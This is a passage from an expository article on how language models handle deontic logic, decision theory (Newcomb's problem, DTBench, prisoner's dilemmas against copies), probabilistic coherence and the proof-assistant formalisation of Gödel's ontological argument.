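Content had a clearer effect. With Ross's pattern excluded, GPT-4o scored 94% on problems that fit common sense, 90.5% on problems with nonsense words and 77% on problems that contradict common sense. "Not permitted" and "obligatory not to" mean the same thing by definition. GPT-4o always inferred the second from the first when the content fitted common sense, but only 70% of the time with nonsense words and 45% when the content contradicted common sense.

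### The same answers under two keys

The answer key follows the standard system on the first eight patterns and ordinary intuition on the three with "or", where the standard system gives the opposite answer. If we mark those three by the standard system instead, GPT-4o's score falls from 84% to 77%, while Llama's rises from 79% to 84%. So which model reasons better about obligation depends on whether the standard system or ordinary intuition is right about Ross's letter and free choice.

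Ozeki and colleagues also tested the models after showing them one solved problem for each pattern, including Ross's own letter example with the answer that the inference fails. This raised GPT-4o's score on Ross's pattern from 40% to 100% and its overall score to 97%, though the same answers would score 72% overall under the standard system of deontic logic. GPT-4o also reached 100% on Ross's pattern by reasoning step by step without worked examples, so it could find the intuitive answer itself. But step-by-step reasoning lowered its score on "not permitted, so obligatory not to" from 72% to 32%.

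Some combinations of answers are wrong under either answer key. Someone who accepts Ross's inference, the step from obligation to permission, and free choice can reason that if you must post a letter, you must post it or burn it, so you may post it or burn it, so you may burn it. The last step is invalid in the standard system, and the first goes against ordinary intuition. Llama accepted Ross's inference 90% of the time, the step from obligation to permission 82% of the time, and free choice 100% of the time. Each inference was tested with different examples, so this doesn't prove that Llama would accept the whole chain about one letter, but that would be easy to test.

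These models date from 2024. In October 2026 the same group published a better design in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 200 problems in ten patterns and labelled each for formal validity and for whether people would accept the inference in everyday reasoning. They tested four open-weight reasoning models and three other open-weight models. Both kinds of model did well when the two labels agreed. When the labels differed, the reasoning models tended to follow the formal one, and on Ross's pattern every model agreed with the everyday label less than half the time.

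Instructions moved the answers towards formal logic more reliably than towards the everyday reading. When told to use strict formal logic, most of the models gave the formal label almost every time. When told to answer as people naturally would, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still split about evenly between the formal and everyday labels. This is a limitation, because someone who asks for the everyday reading should get it. It is less clear that models are wrong to prefer the formal answer by default, since "does B follow from A?" sounds like a question from a logic class. The everyday labels also come from the research literature and the judgement of annotators trained in logic, and Ozeki and colleagues say nobody has yet checked them against ordinary people's judgements on a large scale.

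So a high score can show that a language model follows a particular logic of "ought", or that it draws the inferences people draw, and it has to be clear which of these a benchmark measures. Neither benchmark includes Chisholm's four sentences, which would make a good test. Nearly all deontic logicians agree that the sentences are consistent, so a model that finds a contradiction in them is probably applying the standard system mechanically. There is no agreed answer, however, to whether Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming.

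### Applying a given rule

Deontic logicians disagree much less about whether someone has broken a simple rule. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wason selection task, a classic psychology experiment. For example, the rule might be "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", with four cards that each show one fact and have another on the back. To look for violations, you need to turn over "blood" and "no gloves". Fewer than 10% of people choose the right cards for an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers, but people do much better with rules about conduct.

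All nine language models also did better on the 80 problems about obligation than on the 80 about arbitrary facts. Without worked examples, the difference ranged from 5 to 45 percentage points. The largest gpt-oss model scored 100% on obligation and 70% on arbitrary facts. Familiarity could explain the difference, because a rule about blood and gloves makes sense, while the arbitrary rules paired unrelated things. The results therefore don't show that obligation itself helps.

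Real rules are much longer. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) collected 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, and tested language models on the hardest problems from each area. The best score on the 35 hard tax calculations was 44.4%, by o3 when it wrote a program to work out the answer. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 60%. On baggage fees, o3 reached 91% after seeing worked examples.

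Finding the relevant rule seems to be a large part of the difficulty. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the statute in a file that the models could search, instead of including it all in the question. On the hard tax problems, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%, but the score of Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller model, fell from 34% to 11%. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning setting off, and stronger models have come out since, so current systems probably do better.

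All these tests supply the rules. The correct answer to an immigration problem is whatever the appeals office decided, so a perfect score would mean predicting every decision, including any unjust ones. The logic problems also start from a stated obligation. "You must evade your taxes" entails "you may evade your taxes" in the standard system, and a language model that draws this inference has reasoned correctly, whether or not it can identify that people ought to pay.

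## Tests of decision theory: questions with answers and questions of attitude

Decision theory, like deontic logic, has rules whose consequences anyone can work out, and long-running disputes about which rules to accept. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969.

You walk into a room with two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or take both, and you keep the money. Before you came in, a predictor studied you and guessed what you would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the guess was that you would take only that box, and left it empty if the guess was that you would take both. You know all of this, and that the predictor is usually right.

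Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, adds conditions that most versions of Newcomb's problem leave unstated. You have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, you care only about the money, and you will play only once. If you expected to play again, you might take one box today to earn a better prediction next time.

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself raises the same issue. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, you do better by defecting. But if the other player is a copy of you and will probably choose as you do, the likely outcomes are $3 each or $1 each.

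### What the two theories advise

Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, so your choice counts as evidence about what the predictor did. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your choice could bring about. The two theories nearly always lead to the same choice in everyday decisions.

Let *p* be the probability that the predictor is right about you, whichever choice you make. Under evidential theory, the options are worth:

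- One box: *p* × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking one box is better when 2,000,000*p* is more than 1,001,000, or *p* is above 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough.

Let *q* be your credence that the million is already in the opaque box. Causal decision theory uses the same *q* for both choices, because nothing you do now can change what is in the box. Taking only the opaque box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is always better by $1,000.

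If the opaque box might contain $1,001 instead of a million, taking only that box is better under evidential theory only when 1,001*p* is more than 1,001(1 − *p*) + 1,000, which means *p* must be above about 0.9995.

| Possible prize in the opaque box | Predictor's accuracy | Expected from one box | Expected from both | Evidential theory | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both | Both |
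| $1,000,000 | 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 | One | Both |
| $1,000,000 | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | One | Both |
| $1,001 | 99% | $990.99 | $1,010.01 | Both | Both |
| $1,001 | 99.99% | $1,000.90 | $1,000.10 | One | Both |

The predictor has to be accurate both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Suppose 99% of people take one box, and a predictor always guesses "one box". This predictor is right 99% of the time, but the million is always in the box, so causal and evidential decision theory both advise taking both boxes.

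The calculation for the prisoner's dilemma is similar. If your copy matches your choice with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* under evidential theory and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Under causal theory, you should defect even against a perfect copy.

### Why the arithmetic doesn't choose a theory

Anyone can check the table, because each theory is a rule for turning probabilities and payoffs into advice. The calculations can't show which rule a rational person should follow, because each one assumes a rule. Running the experiment wouldn't settle it either, because both sides expect the people who take one box to leave richer and disagree about whether that matters.

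The main argument for taking both boxes is dominance, meaning that taking both is better whether or not the million is there. It gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't.

One-boxers reply that dominance reasoning is unreliable when the state of the world depends on what you choose. A student could argue that she will either pass or fail, and in either case she will have more free time if she doesn't study. That is a bad argument because studying makes passing more likely. Causal theorists agree about the student, but point out that studying causes people to pass, while taking one box doesn't cause a million dollars to appear. Both sides accept that dominance arguments require independence, but they disagree about whether it has to be causal or evidential.

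The main argument for taking one box is that one-boxers can expect to win more. With a 99% accurate predictor, they average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, so it seems odd to call the two-boxers rational. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has set out to reward one-boxers. The two-boxers who left with $1,000 faced an empty opaque box, and would have got nothing if they had taken only that. Many causal theorists readily accept that, before the prediction, it would be wise to take a pill that turned you into a one-boxer. Their opponents think that a theory has a serious problem if it advises people to stop following it, but it may well be rational to become irrational if someone pays you a million dollars for it.

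Neal thinks that 57 years of debate have failed to produce a consensus because the problem is too abstract. Since the predictor only has to do slightly better than chance, a real one could work from ordinary statistical patterns. Neal argues that common sense favours taking both boxes in such cases. Evidential theorists can resist this, but it is a difficulty for them because their theory says to leave the $1,000 behind even when the predictor is only 51% accurate. Someone who would take both boxes at 51% accuracy and one box at 99.99% doesn't fit either theory.

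Neal also argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts. The simulation might be conscious, and you couldn't tell whether you were the real person or the simulation. Suppose you think the two are equally likely and you care about what the real person wins. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the million to be there. If you are the real person, taking both boxes gains you $1,000. Causal theory then favours taking one box, because the expected gain is $500,000, compared with $500 for taking both. Your uncertainty about which one you are is self-locating, like Sleeping Beauty's, so even the advice of causal theory can depend on how the predictor works.

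Evidential theory has a similar complication. Suppose a gene causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so evidential theory seems to imply that you shouldn't smoke, which most people find absurd. Its defenders reply that you already know whether you have the desire, so smoking tells you nothing more about the gene. A question about what evidential theory implies therefore has a checkable answer only when the case leaves no room for this kind of dispute.

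### DTBench

The main test of language models in this area is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks DTBench scores, the benchmark has 407 capability questions, which have objectively correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, which don't. All are multiple-choice and concern situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of itself, do. Very few involve cases like the smoking gene, for the reason given above.

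In a made-up version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $5,000, the opaque box contains $10,000 or nothing, and the predictor is 70% accurate. Under evidential theory, the expected value is $7,000 for taking only the opaque box and $3,000 + $5,000 = $8,000 for taking both, so you should take both. A language model that has only memorized "evidential theorists take one box" would get this wrong. If the accuracy is 80%, evidential and causal theory disagree, and "which would you take?" becomes a question of attitude.

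Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of the questions. Most are original, so a language model is unlikely to have seen the answers. Emery Cooper, another expert, checked every answer independently. Guessing would score 40%, and the developers think a perfect reasoner would score at or very near 100%. Oesterheld and Cooper belong to the same team, so they could share a mistaken view of what a theory implies, but this is a small worry because most of the answers follow from a calculation.

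Claude Fable 5 scored 98% in August 2026, getting about eight of the capability questions wrong. When Fable 5 refused a question, Cooper and colleagues used an answer from Opus 5, another of Anthropic's language models, so a few of the correct answers may not be Fable 5's. Even so, the best language models can now apply these theories to new cases about as well as the test can measure.

For the attitude questions, DTBench reports how often a language model's answers match evidential theory. This number is harder to interpret, partly because a third theory gives the same answers to nearly all the questions. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your own decision procedure wherever it runs, including inside a predictor or a copy. As in evidential theory, you should therefore take one box and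 cooperate with an exact copy. The two theories give different answers if both boxes are transparent and you can see the million. Your choice is then no longer evidence about the money, so under evidential theory you should take both boxes, while under functional theory you should still take one.

Some of the attitude questions also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent that follows causal theory, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the user. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the causal answer. But someone could easily say no because they don't think an assistant has a duty to report every such detail. In one set of results, Opus 4.7 departed from the evidential answer at least once on 33 questions, and 16 of those were of this mixed kind.

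### What language models say they would do

In June 2025 a blog post, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, reported asking nine language models, "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" All nine chose one box, though Mistral Small did so only after the blogger insisted on an answer. In the early 2026 survey that included Sleeping Beauty, all seven models also chose one box.

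The models did not simply repeat the most common view among philosophers. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 39% of philosophers favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one, while decision theorists favoured two boxes by 73% to 21%. But readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the problem, favoured one box by 63% to 7% in a 2013 survey. GPT-4o and Qwen3 both called the predictor "Omega", the forum's usual name for it, so at least some of what they said probably came from there.

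In the early 2026 survey, the blogger also tested whether the language models would change their answers if the opaque box might hold $1,001 instead of a million. This variation is useful because a million dollars makes one-boxing attractive even to someone who is unsure which theory is right. With a perfect predictor, taking one box gains you $999,000 if evidential theory is right, and taking both gains you only $1,000 if causal theory is right. With $1,001 in place of the million, those gains are $1 and $1,000.

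DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to both boxes. Gemini 3 kept its answer but became much less confident. Claude Opus 4.5 answered that it should still take one box, since it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000. It added that anyone who switched at low stakes had never been a principled one-boxer. DeepSeek assumed a 99% accurate predictor, calculated that both boxes were worth more, and correctly found that one box is worth more only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. Grok 4 did much the same calculation and got about $990 for one box and $1,010 for both, but still chose one box.

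The blogger thought that Grok's answer might be the more principled one. But at 99% accuracy, the $1,001 version is a question with an answer. Evidential and causal theory both advise taking both boxes, as does functional theory as usually applied, so Grok's own numbers counted against its choice. The blogger's question didn't give an accuracy, and Claude's answer is right if the predictor never errs. But Claude's remark about principle is wrong, because a consistent evidential theorist switches as soon as the threshold rises above the predictor's accuracy.

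The same blogger also asked language models about the smoking gene, and every model that answered said it would smoke. Smoking and one-boxing together fit functional decision theory. They also fit evidential decision theory if we accept the reply that you already know your own desires.

These surveys used only one or a few answers per language model, and wording can change the answers a great deal. In another informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes under the default wording, but one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. In its first answer, it may have been reporting what experts believe. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each named functional theory all 100 times. These answers were much more consistent, but they conflict with Fable's default answer to Newcomb's problem,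 since functional theorists take one box. Training can also change these attitudes. In one experiment, reinforcement learning in games against copies of itself made Kimi K2.6 more sympathetic to causal theory.

### Playing against a similar player

In a few trial runs described in the June 2025 post, language models cooperated with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma less often than they took one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have nearly the same structure. This could mean that the models had learned an answer to a famous puzzle and not a general way of choosing. Varying the predictor's accuracy would be a good test, because a follower of evidential decision theory should switch at the threshold and a follower of causal decision theory should never switch.

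Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, ran a similar test with the prisoner's dilemma. They told nine language models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

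Their reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs, with little about the total for both players, so they seem to have cooperated for their own gain. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%, and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as a causal theorist would.

An evidential theorist can't calculate an exact threshold here without choosing a model of what "80% similar" means. Even if it means that the other player does what you do 80% of the time, the threshold depends on what they do the rest of the time. If they do the opposite, then with the payoffs given earlier you should cooperate when similarity is above 71%. If they defect, as most of the language models assumed, then at similarity *p* cooperating is worth 3*p* dollars and defecting is worth $1, so you should cooperate when similarity is above 33%.

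Some results are hard to defend on any interpretation. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Several models cooperated less when the score described differences instead of similarities. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher scores. Neither causal theory, which recommends never cooperating, nor evidential theory, which gives more reason to cooperate with a more similar opponent, supports this pattern.

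## Tests of consistency in degrees of belief

Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of cooperating at 80% similarity and defecting at 90% is a mistake whichever decision theory is right. Degrees of belief can be checked in the same way. Suppose a language model gives a 30% chance that insects can suffer and, in another conversation, a 40% chance that insects and crabs can both suffer. At least one number is wrong, even though nobody knows whether insects can suffer, because the second claim includes the first and so can't be more likely.

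These tests check whether credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. No probability is below 0, a claim that must be true has probability 1, and if two claims can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. People often break these axioms. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a politically engaged woman called Linda, and most participants thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller.

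### The Dutch book argument

The oldest argument for coherence, made by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, is about bets. It assumes that if your credence in a claim is 0.6, you should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and to sell such a ticket for 60 cents or more (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026, *From Prompts to Posteriors*).

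If your credence is 0.6 in both a claim and its negation, you will pay 60 cents for a ticket on each that pays $1 if it is true. Exactly one ticket pays, so you spend $1.20, get $1 back and lose 20 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

The answers about insects also allow a sure loss. Someone with those credences will sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if insects can suffer, and buy one for 40 cents that pays $1 if insects and crabs both can. These trades leave this person 10 cents down. If both can suffer, the two payouts cancel. If insects can suffer and crabs can't, this person also owes $1. If insects can't suffer, neither ticket pays, so the loss is at least 10 cents in every case.

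A Dutch book is possible exactly when credences break the axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that this lets a tester work from the stated probabilities alone, without knowing which events occur. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) scores incoherence by the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar staked, where the stake is the amount a ticket pays. The two credences of 0.6 score 0.10 (20 cents on $2), and the answers about insects score 0.05. The score also equals the smallest adjustment that restores coherence if we spread the change as evenly as possible. Both credences of 0.6 would move by 0.10 to reach 0.5, and both insect answers would move by 0.05 to reach 35%. The score doesn't show which answer was at fault.

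The main objection is that a guaranteed loss shows imprudence, not irrational belief. If a king fined everyone who believed that the earth is round, the belief would be expensive but still reasonable. People can also refuse to bet, or pay less than 60 cents because they dislike risk. Ramsey's defenders reply that the loss only reveals an inconsistency in how the person values the bets. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, so someone who values them at a total of $1.20 has put two prices on the same thing. This is a better argument, but it assumes that the price of a pair of bets should be the sum of their separate prices, which someone who sympathizes with Allais might deny.

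Another reply, which the philosopher James Joyce developed in 1998, appeals to accuracy instead of money. It measures error by the squared distance between each credence and the truth, as in the argument about Sleeping Beauty. If you have 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, your total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. With 0.5 in each, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The coherent pair is therefore closer to the truth in either case, and Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival with this advantage. The proof depends on how we measure error, since with plain distances both pairs have a total error of 1. Defenders of the argument reject plain distance because someone who is 60% confident could then lower their expected error by claiming to be certain.

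Both arguments are about the credences of a single agent, but a language model usually answers each question in a separate conversation. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the answers should still be consistent, because they are estimates of probabilities that have to fit together. If they conflict, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the way of asking distorts them. It seems fair to make an exception when the model plays different roles, since its answers as an optimist need not match its answers as a pessimist. *Revealed Rationality* therefore recommends keeping the role fixed.

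### From an artificial language to philosophy

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small language models from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which worked like "comes before" and "comes after". The models' degrees of belief were inconsistent even though the training texts were consistent. After the models trained further on texts they had generated themselves, their degrees of belief became more coherent and changed in response to new evidence roughly as probability theory requires.

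ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests consistency on philosophical and other conceptual questions. Cooper and colleagues used language models to generate nearly 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types. Each constraint links several questions that ask for probabilities or for a ranking of options. In the simplest type, one copy of a language model gives the probability of A, another gives the probability of "A and B", and the second must not be higher.

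A program screened all the constraints, and the researchers checked and approved 567 by hand. Only those 567 count towards the score in their wider index of conceptual reasoning. The hand check is important because an error in a constraint would penalize a consistent language model. For example, if the wording of B changed the meaning of A, it might be reasonable to give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.

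A score of 100 means perfect consistency, and random guessing scores 0. In August 2026 the best language models were still well below 100. The index as a whole had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, but Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when ACCoRD scores would level off. So the models that answer DTBench's capability questions almost perfectly still give inconsistent probabilities for philosophical claims.

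Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency as a reason not to trust a language model's reasoning on a set of questions by default. That seems right, but passing a check can mean very little. A model that answered 50% to everything would satisfy the conjunction constraint and give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%. It would violate other constraints, since three rival explanations can't each have a 50% chance if only one can be true. This is a good reason to use many types of constraint.

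### The law of total probability

Two answers from a language model may clash only because the model is sensitive to wording. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI systems, now scores this sensitivity separately by comparing a system's probabilities when a question's options are reordered, its labels are swapped or a "not" is added. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separated this kind of noise from lasting incoherence in an October 2026 test of seven language models.

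The test uses the law of total probability, which applies when an event depends on something hidden. For each state the hidden thing could be in, multiply the probability of that state by the probability of the event in that state, then add up the results. In one item, several newspapers have reported on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is either careful or careless, and the evidence makes it 25.8% likely to be careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. So the probability that it closes is

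0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, and also asked directly how likely the plant was to close. The gap between the direct answer and the one calculated from the other probabilities should be zero. Potash measured this gap in log-odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

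For some items, Potash repeated every question in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". Suppose the gaps on one item are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. They average zero, so the answers are unstable but don't lean either way. If the gaps are +0.4, +0.5 and +0.6, the answers clash however the question is worded. The calculation has two parts:

- **Rewording noise.** Find the variance of the three gaps on each item, average it over the items and take the square root.
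- **Lasting incoherence.** Average the three gaps on each item, square the result and average the squares over the items. Then subtract a third of the noise variance, because three wordings don't cancel the noise completely, and take the square root.

| Language model | Average gap | Lasting incoherence | Rewording noise | Reasoning per answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
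| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The first two language models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but most of GLM's was noise, which averaging several answers would reduce, while Gemini's inconsistencies mostly persisted after rewording. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few, which is why its lasting incoherence, an average of squares, is larger than its average gap. These estimates come from only 83 comparisons, and the 95% interval for lasting incoherence excludes zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

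Longer reasoning didn't make the language models more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned least, and when the same model reasoned longer about one wording than another, its answers were no more coherent. The harder items were claims made of several linked parts, with the evidence described only in words. Haiku's average gap was 0.80 on these but 0.11 on verbal descriptions of a faulty pump, so turning words like "usually" into numbers was not the main difficulty. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give higher direct answers than their answers about the parts implied, and Gemini gave lower ones, so one fixed correction would not work for all the models.

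In a set of 300 batteries, technicians charged 196 slowly, and 132 of those (67.35%) kept their capacity. But the technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from an older production line, and among the slowly charged batteries, those from the older line lasted better. If someone picked any of the 300 at random and charged it slowly, the chance that it would keep its capacity would be 60.5%. DeepSeek gave the right value for every part of this calculation, but when asked directly for the chance, it answered 67.35%. The question was about what slow charging would cause, and DeepSeek reported what it was evidence for. This distinction separates causal from evidential decision theory.

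Every item in this study has a known answer, so Potash could also test whether incoherence is a sign of error. For each language model, the direct answers were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times further from the truth when the gap was large (above 0.5) than when it was small (0.1 or less). Part of this is guaranteed, because when two estimates of the same number are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. This guarantee also applies to any question with a correct probability, even if nobody can look it up.

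### Coherent but wrong

Coherence constrains how beliefs relate to one another, but not how they relate to the world. Someone could be certain of the wrong result for every coin toss ever made without violating the probability axioms. Similarly, the two starting credences in the fine-tuning argument led to very different credences in God's existence, and both results are coherent.

Making beliefs coherent can also make them less accurate. In Potash's study, when a model's two answers clashed badly, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Always trusting the rebuilt answer would therefore have made both models coherent, but in these cases it would usually have improved Gemini's answers and worsened Haiku's.

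In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) found a larger effect in two fast classifiers, Jev and Laya, which choose from a list of labels and give each a probability. Joy asked them to label short texts directly, and also to pick a broad category first and then a label within it. On 1,000 customer requests with 150 possible labels, combining the two stages lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Jev also lost accuracy and Laya gained it on two other sets of texts. On one of those sets, Laya's accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but the average mismatch between its confidence and its success rate also rose, from 4.6 to 12.4 percentage points.

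In these studies a researcher could look up the right answers to see which belief to change, which isn't possible for philosophical questions. Suppose a philosopher has thought about insects for years and has good reasons for a credence of 10% that they can suffer, but in an idle moment gives 30% to the claim that insects and crabs can both suffer. Lowering the second credence to 10% or less would make the two coherent, and so would raising the first to 30%. Training that rewards a language model only for coherence would reward both changes equally.

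## Philosophical arguments and logics checked by computer

Coherence tests compare a language model's answers with one another. A proof assistant tests a single argument more strictly, by checking every step. It would have rejected the bad inferences in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's long proofs as soon as a language model wrote them. But someone first has to write the argument in a language the program can read. One of the best-known philosophical arguments to be written this way is Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

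### Putting a modal argument into a proof assistant

Gödel's argument uses the ideas of possibility and necessity, for which most proof assistants have no built-in symbols. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes a method called LogiKEy, which defines these symbols in higher-order logic. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL uses this logic, which allows claims about all properties as well as all things.

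The definitions use possible worlds, as deontic logic does. A proposition becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. Let R*wv* mean that world *v* is accessible from world *w*, in other words possible from its standpoint. Then:

- "Not φ" is true at *w* when φ is false at *w*.
- "If φ then ψ" is true at *w* when φ is false at *w* or ψ is true at *w*.
- "Necessarily φ", written □φ, is true at *w* when ∀*v*(R*wv* → φ*v*), that is, when φ is true at every world accessible from *w*.
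- φ is valid when it is true at every world.

Logicians call this a shallow embedding, because the modal symbols are abbreviations for statements about worlds that Isabelle can already reason about. (A deep embedding treats formulas as data and adds a separate function that gives them meaning. It takes more work but lets a logician prove things about the formulas themselves.) These few lines define the basic modal logic K, and Isabelle derives the usual axioms of K from them. Adding conditions on accessibility gives stronger logics. For example, "if necessarily φ, then φ" is valid for every φ exactly when every world is accessible from itself.

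The user can then run Sledgehammer to look for a proof and Nitpick to look for a countermodel. For Chisholm's four sentences about Jones, these tools confirm that none of the four usual translations into standard deontic logic works.

Computer checks can expose a bad formalization. In a course that Benzmüller and colleagues teach, students begin by treating "Carla knows that P" as a claim that depends only on whether P is true. Isabelle then proves that if Carla knows one truth, she knows them all. When the students redefine knowledge as truth in every world that Carla considers possible, Nitpick finds a countermodel to that conclusion.

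### Gödel's ontological argument

Gödel sketched the argument in 1970, and the logician Dana Scott wrote a variant of it. Both leave one word undefined, "positive", which applies to properties. One property necessarily implies another if, in every accessible world, whatever has the one has the other. Scott's variant has three definitions:

- A being is **God-like** if it has every positive property.
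- A property is an **essence** of a being if the being has it and it necessarily implies every other property the being has.
- A being has **necessary existence** if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.

It also has five axioms:

- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
- Being God-like is positive.
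- A positive property is necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

Gödel's version has an axiom about combining positive properties in place of the one about being God-like. Its definition of essence leaves out the requirement that the being have the property. LEO-II, an automated theorem prover that Benzmüller developed, found that this omission makes Gödel's axioms inconsistent. LEO-II searches for proofs by fixed rules and is not a language model.

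The contradiction is easy to follow. Nothing can differ from itself, so the property of differing from itself necessarily implies every property, which makes it an essence of everything on Gödel's definition. A being with necessary existence would therefore require something that differs from itself, so nothing could have necessary existence. But necessary existence is positive, and for any positive property, the axioms imply that something could have it. Otherwise the property would necessarily imply its negation and both would be positive, which the axioms rule out.

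Scott's extra requirement removes the problem, because nothing has the property of differing from itself. Nitpick found a model of Scott's axioms, which shows that they are consistent. *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller, 2026) reports that Gödel had included the same requirement in one of his earlier versions.

Scott's argument then runs as follows:

1. **A God-like being is possible.** Being God-like is positive, and something could have any positive property.
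2. **Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being.** All of such a being's properties are positive, since otherwise it would have their positive negations and contradict itself. Positive properties are necessarily positive, so any God-like being in any accessible world has all of them too.
3. **If a God-like being exists, there must be one.** It has necessary existence, and being God-like is one of its essences.
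4. **There must be a God-like being.** Some accessible world contains one, so every world accessible from that world does too. If accessibility is symmetric, our own world is among them, and step 3 then applies here.

The program confirms each step, but the same axioms also imply that every truth is necessary, a result philosophers call modal collapse. Suppose your bus is late today. By the axioms, a God-like being exists, and it has the property of being such that your bus is late today. Being God-like is its essence and necessarily implies all its properties, including this one. Every accessible world contains a God-like being, so your bus is late in all of them.

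Most people think the bus could have been on time, so they have to reject an axiom, a definition or the logic. A few philosophers would accept the collapse, but it is still a serious objection to the argument, because someone can find each axiom plausible without noticing that together they imply that nothing could have happened differently.

### Three open questions and what Claude did

The fourth step needs accessibility to be symmetric. Benzmüller and Scott had asked in an earlier article whether some versions of the argument would work in S4, a standard modal logic in which accessibility need not be symmetric. Their tools found neither proofs nor countermodels for three questions:

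- If we add Scott's requirement about essence to Gödel's axioms, does it follow that a God-like being must exist if one is possible?
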